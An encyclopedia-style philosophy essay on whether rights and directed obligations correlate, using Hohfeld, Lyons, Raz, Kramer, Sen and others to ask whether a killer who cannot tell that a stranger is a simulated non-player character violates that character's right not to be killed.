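# Rights, correlative obligations and the killing of simulated non-player characters

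## What are moral rights, obligations and non-player characters?

The correlativity of rights and obligations is the thesis in moral and legal philosophy that one being has a right against another exactly when the other owes it a matching obligation. An employee has a right to her wages, and her employer owes her those wages. The thesis is easy to accept for wages but harder to accept when a man kills a stranger who, unknown to him, is a non-player character (NPC). An NPC is a figure in a simulated world who is controlled by a program and not by anyone outside that world. Suppose the stranger talks, bleeds and begs as the man kills him in an alley, and every sign the killer could check indicates a person, so he has no way of finding out that the stranger is simulated.

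Three plausible claims about rights cannot all be true without some qualification. The first is that rights and obligations come in matching pairs, so the stranger had a right not to be killed by this killer only if this killer had an obligation not to kill him. The second is that a person's obligations depend on what that person is able to do and to know. Together, these claims imply that the stranger's rights depend partly on who killed him. Two people could do the same thing to the same character, and he would have had a right against only one of them. This conflicts with the third claim, that a being's basic rights depend only on what that being is, which is how most people think of the right to life.

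### Hohfeld's four kinds of right

In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld complained that judges used the word "right" for four different things and switched between them mid-argument. He proposed a scheme that pairs each kind of right with a specific position held by the other party, called its correlative.

A claim is a right that someone else do or not do something. Its correlative is a duty. If a landowner has a claim that her neighbour stay off her land, the neighbour has a duty to her to stay off. Hohfeld treats these as equivalent descriptions of one relation.

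A liberty, which Hohfeld called a "privilege", is only the absence of a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the example of a walker who has a right to pick up a shell on a beach, in the sense that she has no duty to leave it. Hohfeld had to invent the term "no-right" for the correlative of a liberty. Here, it means that other people have no claim that she leave the shell.

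Powers and immunities concern changes to rights and duties themselves. A man who invites his neighbour in for coffee uses a power, because he waives his claim that the neighbour keep out and so gives the neighbour a liberty to enter. The correlative of a power is a liability, which here means only that someone else can change one's rights or duties. A liability need not be a burden, since the neighbour gains a liberty, and it is distinct from a duty. Hohfeld's example is a Virginia statute that made certain men "liable to serve as jurors". They had no duty to serve until a court took the steps that created one.

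An immunity is protection from someone else's power. A homeowner has an immunity against a stranger selling her house, because the house remains hers whatever papers the stranger signs. Hohfeld called the stranger's position a disability.

Claims and liberties are the pair that people most often confuse, and Hohfeld distinguished them using the example of a shrimp salad. Suppose the salad's owners tell a guest that he may eat it if he can, but that they don't promise to let him. The guest has a liberty to eat the salad but no claim. He violates nobody's rights if he eats it, and an owner who grips the dish so tightly that he can't get at it doesn't violate any right of his.

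The stranger's "right to life" can be divided in the same way. It might include a liberty to fight back, a power to release others from their duty not to kill him, and an immunity that prevents anyone else, including whoever operates the simulation, from cancelling that duty without his consent. But someone who says the killer violated the stranger's right means that the killer violated his claim not to be killed. From here on, "right" means a claim-right unless another kind is named. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ordinary usage is broader, since people also speak of a parliament's right to declare war, which is a power.

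Some claims hold against everyone at once. In the encyclopedia's example, a child's claim against abuse corresponds to a duty in every other person. A right not to be killed also holds against everyone, so one can treat it as a bundle of claims, one against each agent who might do the killing. It is therefore at least coherent, though it sounds strange, to suppose that the stranger in the alley had a claim against most people but not against this particular man.

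Hohfeld was describing law. He took the pairing of claim and duty from how lawyers already used the words, and it is disputed whether moral rights follow the same rule. If they do, and a stranger had no claim against his killer, then the killer owed the stranger no duty not to kill him, though he may have owed that duty to someone else.

### Owing something to someone

The qualification "as far as the stranger was concerned" is needed because not every obligation is owed to someone. A person who makes a promise owes it to the person she promised to keep her word, and philosophers call this a directed obligation. A rich person may have a duty to give some of her money to charity, but this duty is undirected, because she does not owe the money to any particular poor person and none of them can complain that she gave to someone else. ("Duty" and "obligation" are interchangeable here.) Only directed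 obligations match rights in the way that correlativity requires.

The two kinds of obligation also differ when they are breached. The rich person who gives nothing does wrong, but the person who breaks her promise also wrongs someone, to whom she ordinarily owes an apology and perhaps compensation. So "the killer acted wrongly" and "the killer wronged the stranger" are different accusations, because an act can be wrong without wronging anybody. Much of the argument over simulated characters depends on this distinction.

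The usual view is that one can wrong only those to whom one has a directed obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Cornell disagrees. He imagines someone who overhears a lie meant for someone else, acts on it and comes to harm. On his view, the liar has wronged the eavesdropper, even though the liar's duty to speak honestly was not owed to the eavesdropper. If Cornell is correct, a being without the matching right might still have a grievance. His view remains contested, and the usual one is the better starting point because it closely connects rights, directed obligations and wronging.

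Having an obligation requires different capacities from being owed one. A moral agent is a being that can have obligations. A moral patient is a being that has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake and others can wrong it. Most adult humans are both. Infants and comatose adults are patients but not agents, as are dogs on most views. People do not ordinarily doubt that such beings have a right not to be tortured, but will theories of rights imply that they have no such right, because these theories equate having a right with having control over someone else's duty. The killer in the alley can owe the stranger an obligation only if the killer is an agent and the stranger is a patient. The stranger does not also have to be an agent.

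### Three sorts of non-player character

The description of the case leaves open whether the stranger was a patient, because "non-player character" covers very different things.

The familiar sort of non-player character (NPC) is scripted, like a shopkeeper who repeats four lines or a guard who walks the same route until someone attacks him. In an article that the University of Essex republished in 2022, a writer on the ethics of game worlds calls present characters "not particularly smart" and adds that if they are only entries in a database, they need trouble our consciences no more than characters in a word processor. Nearly everyone agrees about scripted characters, though Brian Tomasik partly dissents. In Reducing Suffering's *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, he argues that such characters differ from animals in the complexity of their thought and feeling, so someone who cares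 a lot about animals may have reason to care a tiny bit about the more elaborate NPCs. Even he gives them only trivial weight for now, and he does not rank the matter near the top of the world's ethical problems. It is reasonable to treat scripted characters as lacking moral status, but this is a judgement about simple programs and could change as the programs do.

A second sort, the lookalike, behaves exactly as a person would but has no moral status. It resembles the "philosophical zombie", which the philosopher David Chalmers describes in *Reality+* (2022) as a near-duplicate of a human being with no conscious inner life at all. The lookalike pleads for its life because its program produces pleading in those circumstances, and there is nobody on whose behalf it pleads. Such a thing may be impossible, and anyone who thinks that behaving like a person is enough for moral status will say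 that it is.

The game developer Marek Rosa (2024) nevertheless writes that the goal should be AI-driven characters that appear conscious or sentient (able to have experiences that feel good or bad) but are as fictional as characters in a film. He also writes that games should not use living beings for entertainment. The characters he describes need not follow a fixed script, so the scripted shopkeeper no longer represents every NPC.

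The last kind of character has moral status. Chalmers argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the original, and that simulated humans would then matter as much as any others. Someone could create such a being unintentionally. *Nonperson Predicates*, a post about the risks of advanced AI, describes a machine that might test hypotheses about people by building models of them. Some of these models could be detailed enough to be people, who would die when the machine discarded them. A character doesn't have to be the equal of a human to have moral status. A simulated dog that could suffer would have it too, presumably about as much as a real dog.

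Calling a character "simulated" does not settle whether it has that status. The word describes how the character is produced, by computation inside a larger program, not whether it can suffer or has anything to lose. Concluding that a simulated character does not matter therefore requires a further premise. Chalmers illustrates this by asking whether, if we were living in a simulation, it would be acceptable for our simulators to kill five of us to save one of them. He thinks it would not, and few people would disagree.

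The draft post *Ethical Zombies* tries to supply such a premise. It argues that simulating a person a billion times and torturing one of the copies is equivalent to exposing that person to a one-in-a-billion risk of torture, and people accept risks of that size all the time. With enough copies, the victim would count for next to nothing, despite being conscious and able to beg for mercy. The author finds this conclusion repellent and asks readers to find the flaw. One reader replied that adding a pleasant world is better than adding a world of torture, however many pleasant worlds already exist. That seems right. A one-in-a-billion risk will almost certainly leave nobody tortured, whereas the billion simulations are certain to contain a victim. Even if the argument worked, it would depend on the vast number of copies, so it would not apply to a simulated stranger who exists only once.

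### The killer's position and four cases

The killer may be a visitor to the simulated world, with a body outside it, or an inhabitant who exists only within it. Chalmers calls visitors "biosims" and inhabitants "pure sims". In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt from his book published in Nautilus, he classes Neo and Trinity from *The Matrix* as biosims and Agent Smith as a pure sim.

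A visitor to a simulation may not know that he is visiting. Someone who puts on a headset to play a game knows that the alley is simulated, but Neo starts out with his body outside the simulation and all his beliefs formed inside it. An inhabitant is himself simulated, as is every victim he could have, so he can hardly plead that his victim was "only" simulated without saying the same of himself.

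The description of a case therefore needs to state what the killer can know separately from where he comes from and what he believes. A killer who never looks has the same evidence available to him as one who looks carefully, even if their beliefs differ. Combining the killer's available evidence with the character's moral status gives four cases.

| | Killer's evidence points to a person | Killer's evidence points to a mere program |
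|---|---|---|
| **Character has moral status** | *Known person*: the killer takes the character for someone who matters, and is right | *Hidden person*: the killer takes the character for an ordinary game figure, and is wrong |
| **Character lacks moral status** | *Hidden program*: the killer has every reason to see a person, and there is none | *Known program*: ordinary play |

The killing in the alley could belong in either box of the left-hand column. If the stranger had moral status, the killer was right about that and wrong only about what his victim was made of, so the case is hard to distinguish from an ordinary murder. If the stranger was a lookalike, the killer wrongly believed he had a victim. The table is a simplification, since moral status may come in degrees and evidence nearly always does.

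Correlativity is hardest to maintain when a character's moral status differs from what the agent's evidence suggests. Suppose that obligations follow the agent's evidence. In the hidden person case, the player who killed what looked like a game figure had no obligation to spare it, so by correlativity a being who can suffer and die had no right against him. In the hidden program case, the agent has an obligation not to kill, and if he owes it to the character, then something that nobody can wrong has a right. If obligations instead follow the facts, neither result arises, but the man in the alley breached no obligation to the stranger, even though he had every reason to think he was killing a person.

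## Does every moral right require that someone else have an obligation?

In the hidden person case, a character who could suffer seemed to have no right against the player who killed him, because the player had no obligation to spare him. This inference assumes correlativity, the principle that every right requires a matching obligation in someone else. If a right can exist without one, the character could have had a right not to be killed even though the player had no obligation to spare him, and much of the puzzle would be solved. Philosophers have proposed several such rights, and it matters whether the examples work and whether they resemble the right not to be killed.

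### Two entailments

Jonker (2023), in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, gives the thesis a precise form:

S has a right against T that T φ if and only if T owes S a duty to φ.

S is the right-holder, T is the other party, and φ stands for anything T might do or refrain from doing, including refraining from killing S. The phrase "if and only if" joins two claims, and a person could accept one and reject the other:

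- Every right entails an obligation. If S has a right that T φ, then T owes it to S to φ.
- Every directed obligation entails a right. If T owes it to S to φ, then S has a right that T φ.

The problem in the hidden person case comes from the claim that rights entail obligations, and the problem in the hidden program case comes from the converse claim that obligations entail rights.

Undirected obligations are not counterexamples to either claim. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people have duties to respect valuable things such as works of art, and that no rights match these duties, since a painting has no rights. Jonker replies that nobody owes this duty to the painting or to anyone else, so it needs no matching right. The example also doesn't challenge the claim that every right requires an obligation, since only a right without an obligation could do that.

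Even when the thesis is restricted to directed obligations, a counterexample is possible in principle, because people can usually tell whom an obligation is to without first asking about rights. The thesis would be true by definition if "directed" simply meant "matched by a right". Raz offers a possible counterexample. You owe it to a friend to listen while she complains about a bad day, yet it sounds strange to say that she has a right to your attention. Jonker suspects that this sounds strange because people associate rights with force, and a friend who forced you to listen would wreck the friendship. A right in the relevant sense only gives her standing to claim your attention, as she does when you drift off towards the television and she objects that she is talking to you. This seems a fair description of how friends behave, and it leaves Raz without a clear counterexample.

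Some philosophers defend the stronger doctrine that all duties, not only directed ones, entail rights in other people. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed this doctrine in *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970), and Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher at Cambridge, holds a version of it. As Michael Green explains in a review for Jotwell (2026), Kramer's "correlativity axiom" pairs every duty with at least one right of the same content. Kramer therefore has to find a right-holder even for the rich person's duty to give to charity. The argument about simulated characters doesn't need this stronger doctrine, because it concerns only what the killer owed to the character.

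### The case for correlativity

Hohfeld's argument was close to a definition. He proposed to reserve the word "right", in its strict sense, for whatever has a correlative duty. On that usage, anyone who claims to have found a right without a duty is using the word for a liberty, a power or an immunity. This usefully answers some supposed counterexamples, but a definition doesn't settle whether moral rights work like legal ones.

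Better support comes from cases where a right and its obligation begin and end together. David Lyons (1970), in *The Correlativity of Rights and Duties*, attacks the general thesis but starts with a case that fits it. Bernard owes Alvin ten dollars. Alvin's right and Bernard's obligation both arise from the unpaid debt, and both end when Bernard pays or Alvin forgives him. A full statement of Alvin's right also specifies who has the obligation, to whom, and what he must do. Lyons compares the statements of the right and the obligation to "A is to the right of B" and "B is to the left of A", since each follows from the other without any further facts.

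A right correlates with an obligation only if both have the same content and involve the same people. Alvin's right to ten dollars from Bernard does not correlate with any obligation Bernard may have to apologise to Alvin, or with what Dana owes Charles. This is obvious for debts, but it will matter in the later discussion of killing.

Kramer has long defended correlativity. In a 1998 essay, *Rights without Trimmings*, he compared a right and its corresponding duty to a slope that goes up when seen from below and down when seen from above. In *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* (2025), he describes a right and a duty "with the same content" as entailing each other.

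The requirement of sameness answers another of Raz's objections. Raz observed that a single right to personal security can be the basis of many duties, such as duties not to assault, rape or imprison the right-holder, so rights and duties don't seem to come in pairs. Kramer replies, and Jonker agrees, that Raz has compared a general right with particular duties. If both are stated at the same level of generality, they do pair up. The right to security goes with a duty to respect security, and the right not to suffer assault goes with a duty not to assault.

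Jonker also explains why the mismatch seems so natural. People state rights in general terms because campaigns and constitutions need short, stirring phrases, and they state duties in specific terms because someone with a duty wants to know exactly what to do. A person who invokes "the right to life", for example, may mean a right not to be killed, a right to rescue or a right to medicine. Each of these needs its own matching obligation, and an argument that establishes one doesn't establish the others.

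If rights and directed obligations are one relation under two descriptions, moral theory has fewer things to define and justify. That simplicity counts in the view's favor but doesn't prove it. Jonker claims only that it puts the burden of proof on the critic, provided that the counterexamples fail.

Even if correlativity were certain, it could not show which duties exist. Green stresses that Kramer's theory is not a theory of justification. A right follows from a duty with the same content, but someone must first establish the duty. Green calls the resulting rights "curiously epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompany moral reasoning but contribute nothing to it. Frydrych's *Rights Correlativity* likewise separates the question of whether rights and duties always exist together from whether one justifies the other. This section addresses only the first question.

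The British philosopher Onora O'Neill uses the entailment from right to obligation as a test that proposed rights can fail. Suppose a man assaults a woman. Everyone had an obligation not to assault her and he broke it, so it's clear who violated her right, even in a place with no courts or police. Now suppose another woman has nothing to eat. No individual could feed everyone who is hungry, and until a law or an agency gives somebody the task, there is nobody she can demand food from as her due. O'Neill concludes that a right to goods or services is empty until institutions assign the obligation. Defenders of such rights often answer that institutions *could* assign it. O'Neill thinks this concedes her point, because the right does not exist until they do.

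O'Neill's conclusion is uncomfortable because it implies that people with the worst governments have the fewest rights. She can reply that others may still have obligations to help them, or to build the missing institutions, without owing this to any particular hungry person. But many people think the hungry person is wronged, not merely unlucky, and they will look for a right that exists even when no one has been assigned the obligation to fulfil it.

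### Rights to act

In Lyons's counterexample, Alvin stands on a soapbox in 1970 and speaks lawfully against American involvement in Vietnam until some members of the crowd assault him and drive him off. They have plainly interfered with his right to speak, but it is unclear which obligation corresponds to that right.

The obvious candidates are the obligations not to assault, threaten or abduct Alvin. Lyons points out that people have those obligations whether or not Alvin has any right to speak. If his speech had been illegal, the men who beat him would still have acted illegally. In Lyons's other example, Lyons may not kill Alvin to stop him from stealing a baby's candy, though Alvin has no right to steal it. So the obligations do not entail the right to speak. Lyons argues that the right does not entail the obligations either. People always have them when somebody exercises the right,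 but only because they have them all the time.

Lyons considers two obligations that might correspond to the right to speak. First, the law might impose a special obligation that protects only speakers, such as a ban on shouting certain abuse at them. But a legal system may or may not contain such a ban, and the right to speak does not seem to depend on it. Second, everyone might have a general obligation not to interfere with anybody. Lyons replies that whether the law imposes this obligation also varies from place to place, and that interference is rarely morally justified whether or not the other person is within his rights.

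He thinks the constitutional right of free speech has even less to do with obligation. The First Amendment removes Congress's power to pass certain laws, and the right correlates with that lack of power. If the states repealed the amendment and Congress never used its new power, Americans could speak just as freely as before and would have the same protection from assault, but they would have lost the constitutional right.

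These are good observations, but they count against correlativity only if "right" covers all four of Hohfeld's positions. The constitutional right is an immunity, as Lyons himself says. Alvin's right to stand on the box and talk is largely a liberty, protected by rights that others not assault or threaten him. Each of those rights has an exactly matching obligation. Kramer adds that this combination is no coincidence. He argues that a society that did not forbid the main forms of violence would not last, so wherever people have legal liberties, they also have some basic rights that protect the use of those liberties. He allows that Mary may have a right that John not prevent her from doing something she has a duty not to do. This explains why the illegal speaker keeps his right not to be beaten even though he has no liberty to speak.

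People do confuse these positions. In *The Concept of Legal Liberty* (1956), Glanville Williams describes an Englishman in the 1890s who had read that subjects have a right to petition Parliament. When his Member of Parliament refused to present his petition, he sued the Member for damages and lost. His right was a liberty to petition, which didn't put the Member under a duty to help him.

The right not to be killed is a right that other people not do something, rather than a right *to act*. It has the same form as Alvin's right to his ten dollars, so Lyons's argument does not affect it. Lyons was not sure that "obligation" is the correct word for general prohibitions such as the one on assault, though he set the matter aside. His doubt seems to be mostly verbal, because a man who beats Alvin owes him an apology and compensation, as one would expect if he had an obligation to Alvin not to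 beat him.

### The heir without an executor

The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick took his counterexample from Scotland's Succession Act of 1964. Under the Act, when someone dies without a will and leaves children, the children have a right to everything a will would have disposed of. They acquire this right before a court has appointed an executor. At that point the parent is dead and nobody has the job of distributing the property, so there appears to be a right with no obligation. The right already has legal effects, because the court gives preference to people with a right in a solvent estate when it chooses the executor.

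Kramer replies that the children have a right against somebody in the interval, since everyone has a duty not to interfere with the distribution of the estate. Jonker doubts that this is enough, because the statute appears to entitle the children to receive the estate, not only to have others leave it alone. He argues instead that the children have a right against *whoever will be appointed executor*, and that this person has the matching duty. The right and the duty still correspond before anyone is appointed, because both refer to the same future executor.

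Ordinary obligations often take this form. The first person across the line has a right to the trophy before anyone knows who that will be. Jonker also considers a simpler description, on which only a conditional rule exists until the appointment: if someone becomes executor, that person will then owe the estate to the children. The right and the duty then come into existence together. He suspects that the two descriptions differ only in notation. However, the simpler one has to deny that the children have the right before the appointment, which fits poorly with MacCormick's point about how courts choose executors. On either description, the heir's case is not an example of a right with no obligation in prospect, because a procedure will produce somebody who has the obligation.

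Jonker applies the same device to right-holders whom nobody can name. A man sets a trap on a national border, in a country whose law protects only people inside it. He has a legal duty not to injure anyone who crosses, yet the traveller who will walk into the trap has no legal rights there until he crosses. Jonker says the man owes this duty to *whoever crosses the border*, and that whoever crosses the border has the matching right. Similarly, a player who cannot tell which characters are conscious may have an obligation to whoever in the simulated world can be wronged. A character that only appeared conscious would not fit that description, so the obligation would not give it a right.

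In *Correlativity*, Perry (2009) explains why earlier attempts to refute Hohfeld's correlativity thesis failed, then tries to refute it with a new counterexample.

### Needs and imperfect obligations

Rights to aid are harder cases, because there may never be a procedure that assigns anyone the duty to provide the aid. Feinberg accepted that a person in need has a kind of claim against the world, even if it is against no one in particular. Such claims are usually called "manifesto rights", because political manifestos often assert claims to food, schooling or medical care that no identifiable person has a duty to provide.

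Feinberg, who made these the best-known examples of rights without obligations, regarded them as potential rights. He thought that many such claims could not yet be grounds for anyone's duties, but that manifesto writers could be forgiven for calling them actual rights in order to press governments to recognise them. If they were rights in the full sense, then some rights would entail no obligation. Like ordinary rights, they give a reason for creating obligations.

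Other philosophers try to supply the missing obligation. Capriati (2011), in *Human Rights*, defends the view that everyone has the positive duties that match human rights. This preserves correlativity but makes the duties hard to state, since several billion people cannot each be required to feed every hungry person. Hinsch and Stepanians write that extending human rights to social and economic claims generally makes it unclear who has the duty and what exactly they have to do. They expect this to weaken people's motivation, because people can easily believe that *someone* should help while doing nothing themselves.

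The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that an obligation can be genuine even if it is vague. He borrows from Kant the idea of an imperfect obligation, which leaves open how, when and for whom a person must act. He holds that anyone in a position to help someone secure a human right has an obligation to think seriously about what he or she can reasonably do. One of his examples is the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when, according to reports at the time, neighbours heard the attack and did not help. (Later accounts greatly reduced the number who understood what was happening.) The murderer broke a perfect obligation not to kill her. In Sen's view, neighbours who could have helped but did nothing also broke an imperfect obligation, even though nobody had specified in advance which of them should do what.

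Sen's neighbours do seem to have failed the woman herself, and not only some general standard of helpfulness, though O'Neill's supporters will say that an obligation to nobody in particular gives nobody a right. One can accept that they failed her and still hold on to correlativity by applying Kramer's requirement that the content of a right match the content of the obligation. If each neighbour owed her serious consideration and whatever reasonable help it led to, she had a right to that from each of them, but not a right that any given neighbour run downstairs. This is less than people usually mean by a right to rescue. Someone who claims that she had a full right to rescue, matched only by imperfect obligations, gives up the entailment from right to obligation and has to explain what her right adds to the fact that she badly needed help.

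Sen's approach lets people discuss a right to food in places where no government has arranged to provide any. Its weakness is that it gives no way to identify who violated the right when the food doesn't arrive. Whether that disqualifies the right depends on what one wants rights for, which is part of what Sen and O'Neill disagree about. We don't need to settle their disagreement here, because neither disputes Genovese's right against her murderer.

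### Rights against everyone

Her right not to be killed was a right against everyone, unlike a debt between two people. It's still easier to match with obligations than a right to aid, because the obligations combine differently.

In a town of 1,000 people, each person has a right not to be killed by each of the other 999, which makes 999,000 rights and as many obligations. Everyone can fulfil all these obligations at once by staying at home. They don't have to decide who goes first, one person's compliance doesn't interfere with another's, and the town can't run out of money for it. If one resident kills another, the killer has broken his obligation to her, and the other 998 have kept theirs.

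Suppose that one of the thousand townspeople is starving. If all the others bring her dinner, most of the food will be wasted, and if each assumes that someone else will bring it, she will get none. She needs only one dinner, so either one person must have the obligation to feed her or the townspeople must share it, and her need alone does not determine which. They also may not be able to feed everyone who needs food, but they can always refrain from killing anyone.

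A right can require action and still have an obvious matching obligation, so the contrast is not exactly between doing something and doing nothing. If a child is drowning and one adult is standing by the pond, that adult must rescue the child. A right to be protected from murderers, however, requires police, or at least neighbours who take turns keeping watch, so it raises the same problems of allocation as a right to food. The stranger in the alley may well lack a right to protection if nobody in his world has the job of protecting him, but he would still have a right not to be killed by the man in front of him.

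### What correlativity requires of the killer

The title question has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the stranger has a right not to be killed only if at least one agent has an obligation not to kill him. On the strong reading, he has a right not to be killed *by a given agent* only if that agent owes it to him not to kill him.

The counterexamples give no reason to retreat to the weak reading for the stranger's right not to be killed. This right is neither a right to act nor a right to goods that somebody must first undertake to provide, and it doesn't depend on anyone appointing an executor. The strong reading also follows from the feature that made the debt such a clear case, which is that the right and the obligation must hold between the same two people. Inferring from other people's obligations that the stranger had a right against his killer would be like sending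 Alvin to collect his ten dollars from Dana, who doesn't owe him the money.

So correlativity still holds in both directions for the right not to be killed, between each possible victim and each possible killer. The stranger had a right that this man not kill him if and only if this man owed it to him not to. We can still say loosely that the stranger "had a right to life", meaning that nearly everybody owed it to him not to kill him. But that does not settle whether the man in the alley violated any right.

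If the stranger had no right against his killer, he may still have had some moral protection. Williams describes a man who attacks someone while too disturbed to know what he is doing. Even if the law places no duty on the attacker, so that he is legally at liberty to attack, his victim has the usual liberty to defend himself. A character with no right against his killer might likewise be free to fight back, and other people might owe it to him not to help the killer.

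Correlativity does not settle whether to reason from obligations to rights or from rights to obligations. Someone confident that the killer, given what he knew, had no obligation to the stranger can infer that the stranger had no right against him. Someone confident that a being who can suffer and die has a right against anyone who would kill him can use the same principle to infer that the killer had an obligation, even if he could not have discovered it.

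## Does the right explain the obligation, or the obligation the right?

If correlativity holds, the stranger's right and his killer's obligation each imply the other, but it doesn't follow that either explains the other. In *The Nature of Rights*, Raz (1988) illustrates the difference by supposing that he owns a whole street. If he bought the houses one at a time, he owns number 12 because he paid for it, and he owns the street because he owns all the houses. If he inherited the whole street from his grandfather, he owns number 12 because he owns the street. In both cases, his owning the street implies that he owns number 12, but only in the second does it explain why.

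Philosophers call this kind of explanation grounding. Correlativity leaves open whether the stranger's right grounds the killer's obligation, the obligation grounds the right, or neither grounds the other. In a doubtful case, someone who thinks rights come first will begin with what the stranger stood to lose, while someone who thinks obligations come first will begin with what could obligate the killer.

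### Rights as grounds of duties

Raz thinks rights explain obligations. In this chapter, first published in 1986 and building on a 1984 article, he proposes that X has a right when X is capable of having rights and, other things being equal, "an aspect of X's well-being (his interest) is ..." for holding someone else to be under a duty.

Apart from corporations and other artificial persons, only beings whose well-being has ultimate value can have rights on this definition. Well-being has ultimate value if it matters for its own sake and not for what it adds to someone else's life. A gardener may have a duty to water the roses, and the roses benefit, but they have no right to the water. Raz thinks the same would be true of a dog if its life had value only as part of its owner's. By the same reasoning, a game character doesn't acquire rights just because thousands of players adore it.

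The interest also has to be a *sufficient* reason for a duty. People often have a reason to help someone even though helping would be generous and nobody could demand it. Preda (2024) highlights the words "other things being equal", which mean that even a weighty interest suffices only when nothing competes with it. If competing considerations defeat the interest altogether, Raz holds that there is no right. If they defeat it only on some occasions, the right still exists but does not cover those occasions, so people can have a right to free expression without a right to libel their neighbours.

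Raz's main argument for putting rights first is that an old right can produce new duties. He thinks the right to take part in politics now requires governments to publish their plans before deciding on them, because modern states have enormous bureaucracies. Someone can also know that every child has a right to education without knowing whether the parents or the community must provide it. If a right were only a list of duties, it's hard to see how anyone could understand the right before the list was complete.

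Duties can be general too, which weakens this argument. A critic can use Jonker's point about matching levels of generality to say that governments always had a duty to let citizens take part, and that this duty now involves publishing plans. The general duty then has the same history as the general right, and neither has to come first.

Raz has a better argument, which starts from the interest itself. Plausibly, a would-be killer must hold back *because* his victim would otherwise lose his life. But then the interest explains the duty more than the right does, and Raz accepts this. He describes rights as "intermediate conclusions" between ultimate values and duties. They are useful because people who disagree about why promising matters can still agree that there is a right to promise, and reason from it. A critic could accept everything Raz writes about interests and still doubt that the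 right is a separate step between the interest and the duty.

Some rights don't seem to rest on the holder's interest. Journalists, for example, have a right to protect their sources, and Raz explains that a journalist's interest in gathering information deserves protection because it serves the public. Cruft, in *Human Rights as Rights*, calls this "an admission of defeat", since the journalist's own interest isn't enough to justify the duty. The objection matters less for killing, because a person's interest in staying alive doesn't need the public's interest to support it.

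Even on Raz's account, the stranger's interest doesn't automatically give him a right against everyone. Raz notes that an interest may be sufficient to put some people under a duty and not others. Children, for example, have a right that their own parents maintain them. So a philosopher who believes that rights explain obligations must still ask whether the stranger's interest was enough to put this particular man under a duty.

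### Rights as the other end of a duty

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham derived rights from duties. If someone owes a duty to another party, he wrote in 1780, that party has a right to its performance. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2024* (2024), a set of course notes, describes rights so understood as "the shadow of duties". On this view, to have a right is to be owed something by someone.

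Promises fit this view well. Suppose a man promises to visit his aunt, who would secretly prefer an afternoon alone. She still has a right that he come, and the obvious explanation is that he bound himself to her. Raz can also explain the right, but less directly, because he has to base it on an interest of hers. He suggests that she, like everyone, has an interest in being able to form special bonds with other people, and so in having them keep their promises to her.

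The two views disagree more sharply about duties that aren't based on anyone's interests. Raz imagines someone who thinks that John must respect Judy simply because John is a person and every person owes respect to every other. If that were the whole reason, Raz argues, John would have a duty but Judy would have no matching right, because the duty wouldn't be based on her interest. Someone who puts obligations first has no reason to agree, because on that view Judy has a right as long as John owes the respect *to her*.

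Bentham's approach must still explain what makes a duty one that John owes to Judy, and not merely a duty about her, because a duty can affect many people but be owed to only one of them. The two traditional explanations are the will theory and the interest theory.

### Who holds the right?

Sreenivasan (2005), in *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights*, presents both theories as ways of identifying who holds the right when someone has a duty. According to the will theory, the right-holder is whoever has some control over the duty. H. L. A. Hart, the legal philosopher who did most to develop this theory, divided full control into three powers. If a builder has agreed to mend a woman's roof, for example, she can release him from the job, decide whether to sue him if he fails to do it, and let him off any compensation he then owes her. Hart called such a duty a form of "normative property" belonging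 to the right-holder.

This makes clear what it means for the builder to owe the work to her and not to the neighbours, who might also want the roof mended. But some rights seem stronger because their holders can't waive them. In many places, an employee can't agree to work in dangerous conditions, and a person can't sell herself into slavery. The will theory implies that each power the law takes away leaves the holder with less of a right.

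The legal philosopher Nigel Simmonds replied that such people usually keep some of Hart's powers, such as the power to sue. He accepted that the law gives them no claim where they keep none, as with the criminal law against murder, but insisted that the *moral* duty not to murder can be waived. Sreenivasan answers that this misses the point, because the will theory makes the idea of an unwaivable right incoherent, like a married bachelor. Philosophers could hardly argue about whether the right not to be killed is unwaivable if that idea made no sense.

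The will theory also gives no rights to infants or comatose adults. Sreenivasan bases his objection on the comatose adults because he finds the case of children more open to dispute.

The interest theory avoids these problems. It assigns the right to whoever is appropriately related to the duty's benefit, usually the one who benefits or the one the duty is meant to benefit. Babies and comatose patients both benefit when people don't hurt them.

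The difficulty for the interest theory is that too many people can benefit from the same duty. Suppose a man promises his brother to pay their sister £100, which she plans to spend on her child. Most people would say that he owes the payment to his brother, but the interest theory seems to give the sister a right as well, and then the child. Kramer, who defends the theory, proposes that someone has a right if proof that she suffered a certain detriment would be enough to prove a breach of the duty. The sister passes this test, because the man broke his promise if she didn't get her £100. The child doesn't pass by missing out on a present, because the man may have paid and the sister spent the money on herself. Sreenivasan replies that it isn't clear how the brother passes, although the promise was made to him. Kramer thinks that critics beg the question when they deny that the sister has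 a right.

Sreenivasan proposes a hybrid of the two theories, on which a person has a right when her control over someone's duty matches, by design, the amount of control that would best serve her interests overall. The woman with the leaking roof does best with full control, and she has it. The employee does best without the power to agree to dangerous conditions, and she lacks that power for her own protection. The sister has no control over the promised £100, but nobody withheld that control for her sake, so she has no right, and her child doesn't have one either.

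Wenar (2005), in *The Nature of Rights* (not Raz's chapter of the same title), thinks that rights serve several purposes rather than one. A judge who must impose a mandatory sentence has a right to impose it, yet she has no choice in the matter, and the right hardly exists for her benefit. A claim-right can protect someone from harm, provide for someone in need, or entitle someone to a performance such as wages. This account matches ordinary speech better than either traditional theory does, but it doesn't explain what makes a duty owed to a particular person, a question Wenar openly sets aside.

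Philosophers dispute how new these proposals are. Frydrych (2019), in *What Is the Will Theory of Rights?*, counts both as versions of the interest theory. None of the theories settles whether rights explain duties or duties explain rights. Raz and Kramer both connect rights with interests, but Raz makes rights the grounds of duties, while Kramer treats a right and its duty as two descriptions of one relation.

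### Neither comes first

In *What is it to Wrong Someone?* (2004), Thompson reads Hohfeld's correlative rights and obligations as a single relation, just as "Anna kisses Ben" and "Ben is kissed by Anna" describe a single relation. It would be odd to ask which of those two facts about Anna and Ben explains the other. Several philosophers have tried to say what kind of relation this is between a right and an obligation.

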